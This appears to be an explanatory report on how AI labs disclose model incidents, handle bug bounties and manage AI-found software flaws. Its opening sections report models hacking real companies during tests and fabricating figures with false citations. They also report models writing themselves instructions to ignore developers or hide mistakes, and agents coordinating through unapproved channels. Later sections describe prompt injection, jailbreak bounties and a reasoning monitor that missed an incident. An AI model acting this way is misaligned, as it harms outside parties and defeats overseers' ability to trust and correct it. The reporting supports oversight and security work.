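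Anthropic also withdrew a favourable claim about its models. In July, it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models thought they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour would have missed one incident because the model's reasoning was so persuasive. A fast disclosure can therefore get important things wrong, but this one let readers know about the break-ins sooner, and Anthropic corrected its mistakes publicly.

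On 4 August, AISI, a government tester, publicly reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. This incident did not involve Irregular's error. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Meta's incident came out through the press on 5 August, when people familiar with it described it to The Information. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service and said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Without knowing when Meta found out, nobody can tell whether it was about to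 disclose the incident or hoped to keep it quiet.

In a letter to Meta dated 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations before something worse happened.

Judging by the dates, Google kept quiet the longest of the three. Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in public code repositories. Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. By September, Google was one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed such a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

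Google argued that the incidents did not need public disclosure because they had caused no harm. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty programme. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not consider Gemini misaligned because it stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

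The comparison with a bug bounty is poor because companies that offer bounties invite people to attack them under set rules, and the three companies had not invited Gemini. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real attacks, which matters even when an attack does no damage.

Still, Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Those with the strongest claim to know were therefore informed, which makes Google's choice not to publish better than OpenAI's in 2023, when OpenAI told neither the public nor the police. But by not publishing, Google kept other developers and the public from learning that a fault already reported by two rivals had affected a third lab.

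### Regular reports on model behaviour

The wiki episode led OpenAI to promise a more regular system for reporting misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose unauthorised actions, attempts to escape oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An incident doesn't have to cause harm or be part of a pattern to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By that standard, OpenAI should have reported the wiki episode, and Google would have had to report Gemini's break-ins if it had been under the same framework.

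OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used an access key left exposed online. When the key did not get it the figures, the model made them up and attributed them to the source it was supposed to use. In another, a model had already found the answer to a question about lakes but uploaded its own file to the internet so it would have something to cite.

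Two reports were about the summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. An unreleased model added instructions unrelated to its task, including one to ignore messages from its developers. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes left itself instructions to hide mistakes from the user. The remaining reports described agents that communicated through the internal software store or shared a spreadsheet through a public website.

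OpenAI published the first two cases 114 days after discovering them on 25 May, and the developer-ignoring instructions 38 days after finding them on 9 August, based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. To publish faster, OpenAI now intends to release reports even before it has fully fixed the behaviour, instead of saving up several cases.

OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave, but it did give a frequency for one of them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour appeared in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Figures like these are more useful than another striking example because readers can see whether a problem is growing, though they cover only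 what the monitor could recognise.

Anthropic has also promised to publish what it learns about its models' behaviour without waiting for the next system card, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such promises can shorten the delay between discovery and publication, but they don't help with behaviour that nobody has found. For example, OpenAI's monitor quickly caught the model that got online in September, but nobody noticed other cases of unauthorised internet access until a later review.

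### Why the table can't give a rate of concealment

The table includes only incidents that became public. It omits any that a lab has successfully hidden or that nobody has noticed, so the share of listed incidents first reported by someone other than the lab means very little.

Suppose a lab knows of 20 incidents. It publishes 8 and keeps 12 quiet, and journalists uncover 3 of the 12. Outsiders then know of 11 incidents, of which the lab kept 3 quiet, or 27%, while the true share is 60%. A lab that had only 11 incidents and kept 3 quiet, all of which came out, would have the same public record, but its true share would be 27%.

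On the other hand, the table may over-represent secrets, because it draws partly on the news and journalists take more interest in a secret than in an incident that a lab mentions on page 90 of a system card. The count also depends on how incidents are grouped. Anthropic's three break-ins share a row, although they involved three models and three victims, while several rows come from testing by a single contractor. The table also leaves out the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos reported in April 2026, most of OpenAI's smaller reports, and break-ins by security researchers, such as Cathedral's at Anthropic.

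The table is also unreliable for comparing labs, because a lab that searches less will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept searching. xAI has no row in the table, which could mean that it had no incidents, didn't notice them or didn't disclose them.

To estimate how often labs conceal incidents, someone independent would need to compare a lab's internal incident records with what it had published. METR may come close to doing this at Anthropic. Under their agreement, METR can examine records from outside the periods when the four incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation is initially planned to last eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs.

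## What happens when an outsider reports a flaw to a lab?

When an outsider reports a flaw, the lab usually decides how serious it is, how much to pay for it and when the public may hear about it. In three prominent cases from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the flaws quickly once the right people knew about them. But one report to OpenAI made no progress until its author contacted people he knew there, and the other two cases led to arguments about the researchers' conduct.

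### From report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the owner of flawed software first, and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. This keeps attackers from learning about a flaw while it still works. OpenAI's published rules follow the usual steps:

1. The researcher sends a report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days.
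2. In triage, security staff check whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do.
3. Engineers fix it, while both sides keep the details confidential.
4. OpenAI credits the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change, and may pay a reward.
5. OpenAI and the researcher agree on when to publish. Some flaws also get a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

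A flaw can stay hidden at several of these steps. Staff may not read the report, or the programme may exclude that kind of flaw. The company may also fix the flaw without telling anyone, or forbid the researcher to talk about it.

In 2023 TechTarget reported that OpenAI's bug bounty programme barred researchers from publicly disclosing what they had submitted, and noted that such terms let companies patch flaws silently. An undated copy of the rules, which still lists a top reward of $20,000, is less strict. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it "aims" to do within 90 days. Because this is a target, not a deadline, a researcher who published on day 91 without permission would be breaking the rules and could lose the legal protection that comes with following them. By contrast, when Anthropic finds flaws in other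 companies' software, it sets the publication date itself.

OpenAI can also fix many flaws without a public record. OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app, but not to flaws on its own servers or to misconfigurations. This is partly sensible, because users have to install app updates but can do nothing about a server flaw. However, they might still want to know if a server flaw could have let a stranger read their chats.

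Even when OpenAI publishes a record of a flaw, it may come late. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026), the entry for a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that could have exposed users' browsing history, is dated 5 June 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 1.2025.288.15. That number appears to contain the year and the day of the year, which would date the fixed version to mid-October 2025, almost eight months before the entry. OpenAI's policy on these records is dated November 2025, which may explain some of the delay.

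### Hacktron and the staff accounts

On 25 July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them into OpenAI's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron's Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini write that they combined a flaw in OpenAI's login system with one in its help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, helped them find the forum flaw, and the project took less than 72 hours.

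Hacktron sent its report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, before it entered any staff accounts. That afternoon it used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository, which proved it had access without requiring it to read anything sensitive. It added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the report. Discourse, which Hacktron had also told, published a security notice and a patch three days later.

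Independent researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI had initially disregarded their findings. This conflicts with Hacktron's own timeline, in which OpenAI fixed the problem the same day. Hacktron's complaint was about how OpenAI treated it. The newspaper reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Pedhapati said they felt OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and a spokesman thanked the researchers for sharing their findings.

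OpenAI had some grounds for complaint if the rules in the undated copy were still in force. They required researchers to use only their own accounts unless OpenAI had authorised otherwise, and to stop testing as soon as a flaw exposed other people's data. Hacktron went further after sending its report. Another firm, Parameter Labs, stayed within these limits in October, when it found that opening a shared ChatGPT link could expose a user's private chats. It tested the flaw only on its own accounts, according to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*. But Hacktron could hardly have demonstrated the most serious part of its finding, that an intruder could reach OpenAI's code, using only its own accounts.

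The forum itself was outside the programme. When OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, it said that the award was for the flaw in its own login system and did not cover the actions against Discourse, because its rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since it can't simply give strangers permission to attack servers that another company runs. The exclusion still left a gap. Hacktron had suspected beforehand that the forum could be a way into OpenAI's other services, but it could not test this without breaking the rules. A criminal would not have been deterred. (The Atlas flaw also involved an OpenAI forum, though a different one.)

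Pedhapati criticised OpenAI for relying on outside services for critical work, and said the hack could have given him full access to its Slack messages. Building its own tools would not necessarily make the company safer, because they would have flaws too and fewer outsiders would be looking for them. His criticism is stronger on how much the outside services could reach, since a help forum should not have been a route to the company's code.

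### Objective-See and the stalled report

In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies Mac security, reported a flaw in the ChatGPT app for the Mac. A malicious program already on the computer could take control of the app, read the user's entire chat history and act through the user's browser.

Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, told The New York Times that the report sat neglected in OpenAI's bounty programme. He said it reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. OpenAI did act immediately on Hacktron's report, but if Wardle's account is right, it did not do so on his.

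The delay was short by industry standards. OpenAI logged the fix on 25 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), at most 24 days after the report. Wardle's need for personal contacts is more worrying. A researcher who knew nobody at OpenAI would have had to keep waiting, and outsiders cannot know how many reports are stuck this way.

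The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI told the public. The New York Times wrote that OpenAI acknowledged the bug in its release notes without disclosing details. But the flaw has a public CVE number, and OpenAI's security log names the version that fixes it. A careful user could find out that they had to update, but would have needed Wardle's account to learn how much the flaw allowed an attacker to do.

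OpenAI paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low compared with what other companies would pay for such a severe flaw. The undated copy of OpenAI's rules lists rewards from $200 upwards, so this was near the bottom of the scale. An attacker first had to get a malicious program onto the victim's computer, which limits the danger, and Infobae found no known victims. Wardle countered that AI assistants need a great deal of access to do their work, like a doorman with keys to every room, so a program that could do little by itself can do a lot once it controls the assistant.

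Shane Bauer, another OpenAI spokesman, said the company was continuing to improve its security practices but needed to move faster. By early October, OpenAI was reviewing another report from Wardle about the link between ChatGPT and its new always-on assistant, Dots. Wardle had also found a flaw, since fixed, in the dictation feature of Meta's Muse assistant.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar dispute in October with a much less friendly group. Cathedral, a months-old startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that it had got into some of the lab's internal business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in and failed, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software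 in less than 12 hours.

Cathedral accessed meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held basic account records, as well as contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations.

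Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access "the same day". It is unclear whether that means the day of the alert or the day of the report. Shutting off access on the day of the alert would be much better evidence that the monitoring worked. According to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic also informed federal officials.

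Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report about a famous company is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to sound calm about the break-in. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security. A senior administration official, speaking anonymously, disagreed, saying that if a new company could break in, Chinese hackers would probably not find it hard.

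Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He said connections to outside software were a problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. His view seems about right. Nobody stole a model, and Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attempts. But Cathedral's agents reached messages about unreleased models in less than a day, and such messages can be valuable to a rival or a foreign government.

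The argument about the rules is harder to judge. Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the terms of its bounty programme by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said that it had accessed minimal data, in line with industry practice. Both statements could be true, since a researcher can look at very little and still leave some of it out of the report. But an omission would matter, because a company needs to know everything an intruder touched before it can be sure that its systems are clean. Only Anthropic's and Cathedral's records could show whether Cathedral left anything out, and neither company has published them.

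The table sets these cases beside the one from Parameter Labs, whose report OpenAI rated critical after three days.

| Who reported | To whom | Reported | Hole closed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron | OpenAI | 25 July | Same day | $6,500 |
| Objective-See | OpenAI | September | By 25 September | $500 |
| Parameter Labs | OpenAI | 18 October | 26 October | $5,000 |
| Cathedral | Anthropic | Early October | "The same day" | None reported |

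### OpenAI's higher rewards

OpenAI raised its rewards in early November, after what Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calls fairly low payments by competitors' standards. Most headlines gave the new maximum of $172,000, but this is the old maximum with bonuses added. OpenAI has offered up to $100,000 for exceptional findings since March 2025. A researcher can now multiply that by 1.15 for a high-quality report and by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature. There is also a bonus for loyalty to the programme, which must be 1.15 at the highest level to produce OpenAI's total:

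$100,000 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $171,925

The increase for ordinary critical flaws is much larger. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reproduces OpenAI's example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The table shows the maximum reward for each kind of finding. The middle column of new rewards is for a newcomer who writes an excellent report about an older feature.

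| Finding | Before | New base | With the quality bonus only | With all three bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click account takeover | $6,500 | $30,000 | $34,500 | $51,577 |
| Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 | $171,925 |

OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Parameter Labs should qualify, because it reported its flaw on 18 October. Hacktron and Objective-See both received their rewards by the end of September, so they fall outside the 30-day period.

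Better rewards should persuade more skilled people to look for flaws and report them instead of selling them. But better rewards would not have got Wardle's report to the right engineers any sooner, and might have made his wait longer, since more money attracts more reports. In January 2026 the open-source project curl ended its bounty programme after a flood of unreliable reports, many written with AI. OpenAI's quality bonus may help, because it rewards researchers who supply a working demonstration that engineers can repeat. OpenAI's engineers also use the company's models to reproduce flaws and test fixes.

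However, the quality bonus conflicts with the older rules. OpenAI wants researchers to show how much damage a flaw could do, but also to stop at the first sign of someone else's data, and Hacktron's case showed how those aims can conflict. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving researchers dummy staff accounts and a dummy repository to break into.

Cathedral is also OpenAI's partner in its next security sprint, in which Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said OpenAI was "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. A contract lets both sides agree in advance on what the testers may touch, which could prevent a repeat of Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic. It may also leave the public knowing less. In its announcement, which Mediafax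 reproduced, OpenAI did not promise to publish what Cathedral finds.

### When the flaw is in the model

A bounty programme works best when a flaw has a definite location and a definite fix. If a website shows one user's chats to another, an engineer can find the faulty code, change it and check that the problem has gone. Flaws in a model's behaviour seldom have such a clear location or fix. A jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others. Engineers have no single faulty line to correct, and training a model to refuse one version of a request may leave it open to a slightly different one.

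In the undated copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI gave much the same explanation for excluding jailbreaks, false answers and other model problems from its security programme, and asked people to report them through a web form instead. Researchers who followed the rules had the same legal protection as those looking for software flaws, but could expect payment only in "very limited" cases. OpenAI's CVE policy also excludes such flaws, so even a serious jailbreak would not get an entry in the public catalogue. Discourse published a notice telling everyone who ran its software to update it, but other developers get no equivalent notice of a jailbreak that might also work on their models.

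OpenAI has since started paying for some reports in this area, through a separate safety bounty launched in March 2026, mainly for flaws in AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the user's agent follows them. OpenAI accepts a report of prompt injection only if the agent misbehaves at least half the time.

The threshold makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works one time in ten, the chance is only 41%, and they might wrongly dismiss the report. But the less reliable attack is still dangerous, because an attacker who planted it where 50 people's agents would read it could expect to hijack about five of them.

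OpenAI now has three programmes with very different terms:

| OpenAI programme | What it covers | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws in software and infrastructure | The public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | The public | $7,500 |
| Biology | Universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological harm | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

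SecurityWeek reports the $7,500 figure and notes that OpenAI sets the amounts at its discretion. A researcher who can hijack other people's agents therefore stands to earn much less than one who can take over their accounts, although an agent with access to someone's email and files could do comparable damage. The safety programme still excludes ordinary jailbreaks unless they offer a direct path to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them.

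Anthropic divides its bounties in a similar way. One part of its programme, which runs on the platform HackerOne, is for technical flaws in its systems. The other is for universal jailbreaks of Claude's protections, and researchers can join it only by invitation.

In July 2026 OpenAI made its biology programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Secrecy is easiest to defend for this programme, because publishing a method that gets a model to help with biological weapons could be disastrous, particularly if the company has no reliable fix. But a non-disclosure agreement may also stop researchers from revealing that they succeeded. OpenAI could publish how many universal jailbreaks researchers found in each model and how long each one kept working, without describing any of them.

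## What do labs do with the flaws their models find in other people's software?

Labs usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's owner about a flaw before making it public. But AI models now find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

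### The 33,000 serious flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, so that they could fix important software before attackers got a comparable model. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, according to CyberScoop, and about 150 more organisations joined in June.

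On 6 October Anthropic announced that these partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the figure "likely an undercount" because only some partners had answered its survey, and that it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier is uncertain, since the partners that answered may be the ones that searched hardest.

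Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that 33 organisations supplied the data and that more than 9,300 patches had been released. If each patch fixes one flaw, the patches cover about 7% of the total.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Partners have mainly searched their own code, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it quickly and without telling anyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and that companies scanning their own code with a weaker Claude model patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source repairs are slower because they often depend on volunteers, but they leave a public record.

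### From candidate to patch

Anthropic calls every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds a "candidate". It passes candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that independent check, including to those who ask for all findings.

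By the May update, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidate flaws critical or high. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws, some of them unreviewed. Maintainers had patched 75, though most of the 90 days that Anthropic allowed for repairs remained.

The next table covers flaws of all severities. The May figures come from The Decoder and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

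| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 4,476 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 4,283 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

The models produced more than three new candidate flaws for each one the firms reviewed. At their average pace over those months, about 27 a day, the firms would need roughly three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if Claude found no more. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings remains the bottleneck.

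The reports include 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly, which may contain false positives. Only 1,862 were sent after an outside firm had confirmed them, so up to 4,147 confirmed findings were not reported after confirmation. Some of those are duplicates or bugs that someone else had already reported, but about 2,100 would remain even if every entry Anthropic has marked as a duplicate or withdrawn came from this group. Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many confirmed bugs that it has not reported, and blames limited capacity. The people responsible for the code may therefore be unaware of real weaknesses that the lab and its contractors know about.

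### What an outside audit found

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of reported findings, so the other 412 fixes are probably entries that the ledger still lists as reported because their details are not yet public. If so, 629 is the better count of fixes, and 217 is closer to the number that outsiders can inspect.

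Garrity also points to duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. He had warned that other people would find flaws while Anthropic held them, and he treats the rise as confirmation. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) don't support his reading, because Anthropic counts an entry as a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, and as withdrawn when outsiders already knew about the flaw.

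Garrity's previous audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, offers better evidence for his warning. It found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the October figure of 33,000 relied on Claude's ratings and those ratings were inflated to the same degree, maintainers would put it nearer 18,500.

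Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its contractors reviewed were real. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix, so a maintainer could find far fewer of them useful. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Nine were still waiting for a decision.

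VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. The service sends findings without human review to maintainers who sign up, so the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to those findings. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

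Finally, Garrity argues that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits Anthropic with finding. This may mean that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, or that private reporting worked and users had patches in time. The count also excludes the thousands of findings that remain secret.

### Deadlines, and who hears first

Google helped establish a strict 90-day deadline for software owners to fix reported flaws, and in 2015 it clashed with Microsoft by publishing a flaw under that rule. In July 2025 its Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of earlier notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Google included Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws, in the trial.

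Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines, while OpenAI sets none. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days; for reports sent from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | None |
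| Main exceptions | 14 more days if the owner is making progress; a 7-day target if attackers are already using the flaw | Normally waits for the owner's consent, but may publish if attackers are using the flaw, the owner fails to act, or the law requires it |
| If the owner doesn't reply | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days | May publish or inform other bodies |
| Governments | Names no government body to inform | May inform the US cybersecurity agency CISA and similar bodies abroad, even without the owner's consent |

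Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts when it sends a report, not when Claude finds the flaw. Anthropic could therefore take months to report a confirmed flaw without missing the deadline. The policy says only that Anthropic aims to notify owners as soon as possible.

Anthropic has also been slow to publish flaws after its deadlines pass. In June, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that were past the 90-day limit but still secret, with another 168 due to reach it within 30 days. In November, Help Net Security reported that some serious flaws were still overdue. Anthropic may have had good reason to delay, to protect users of unpatched software, but a shorter deadline will change little if it often publishes late.

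OpenAI's policy leaves it more freedom. The company can publish whenever it considers this essential to protect its users or the public, and it can depart from the policy altogether. A security engineer must review each automated finding before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, which is a sensible precaution but lets it protect its own systems while other users are still waiting.

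Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Some had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, and partners may now share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). Financial regulators had pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners decide whether to share, so regulators may still not be told about the findings.

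The US government can also learn of flaws early because the Pentagon has used Mythos to find and patch them in government software. Anthropic also works with the government to vet organisations before giving them its least restricted models. Neither arrangement shows that the government sees the flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software but not published.

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, gave them a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Anti-Abuse's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing Reveal Thousands of Severe Flaws*. OpenAI's disclosure policy does not require it to publish how many flaws it has found or is holding.

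### Proving what a lab knew, and when

A lab can keep a flaw secret and still prove later that it knew about it. The lab runs its written description of the flaw through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the description, and changing a single letter of the description produces a different fingerprint. When the lab publishes the description, anyone can run it through the same function and compare the two fingerprints. If they match, the lab must have had that exact text by the time it published the first fingerprint.

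Anthropic fingerprints its descriptions of flaws using a function called SHA-3-512. Each description includes the project, the location of the flaw, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. The descriptions follow a fixed layout because even a stray space would change the fingerprint. The detail also helps keep the flaw secret. If Anthropic fingerprinted only a project's name and a type of bug, an attacker could try every likely combination until one matched.

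Before a maintainer gets the report, the ledger shows the fingerprint and a date. The severity appears later, and the project's name appears once the disclosure period ends. Anthropic says it never removes a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding.

The dates are less reliable than the fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the fingerprint. A cautious reader would therefore trust only the date outsiders first saw the fingerprint, which may be weeks after the recorded date because Anthropic adds entries in occasional batches.

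The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In November it held 193 fingerprints of unreported flaws, while roughly 2,100 or more confirmed findings may have been unreported. If Anthropic published a fingerprint of each flaw on the day a contractor confirmed it, outsiders could later measure how long Anthropic waited to tell the maintainer.

OpenAI's policy doesn't mention fingerprints. Google's early notices also show that it has reported a flaw. They name the product, which makes them more useful to customers but gives attackers a hint about where to look.

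### How long should a lab wait?

The case for delaying publication is that attackers act quickly once a flaw is public. FOSSA cites research by the security company Rapid7, which found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had fallen from 8.5 days to 5 in a year. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update, so publishing them immediately would often give attackers a head start. The true average is probably longer, because the two-week figure presumably covers only patched flaws, and maintainers had patched just 75 of about 530 when Anthropic published the update.

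Users need time to install a fix, so Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

But secrecy keeps users from protecting themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. It also works only while nobody else finds the flaw, and Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. Google has confirmed that attackers used an exploit developed with AI, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

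The risk of delaying disclosure depends heavily on how quickly other people find the same flaws. Suppose a lab holds 1,000 secret flaws and other people independently find 5% of the remaining ones each month. They would find 50 in the first month and 143 in total after three months. At 20% a month, they would find 200 and 488. A 90-day delay that is reasonable at the lower rate would, at the higher one, give other people time to find almost half the flaws, and some of those people could be criminals.

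Delay also favours organisations that can search for flaws themselves. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that early access gave defenders time before similar models became widely available. Starting with companies that run critical software is reasonable, because their repairs also protect their customers. Still, a small company outside the programme faced the same attackers without the model or its findings. Concentrating so much knowledge also creates a target for attackers, and unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos in April.

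More help for maintainers would make the choice easier. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Between May and November, it reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three a day.

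## Who must be told about an incident, and may employees speak?

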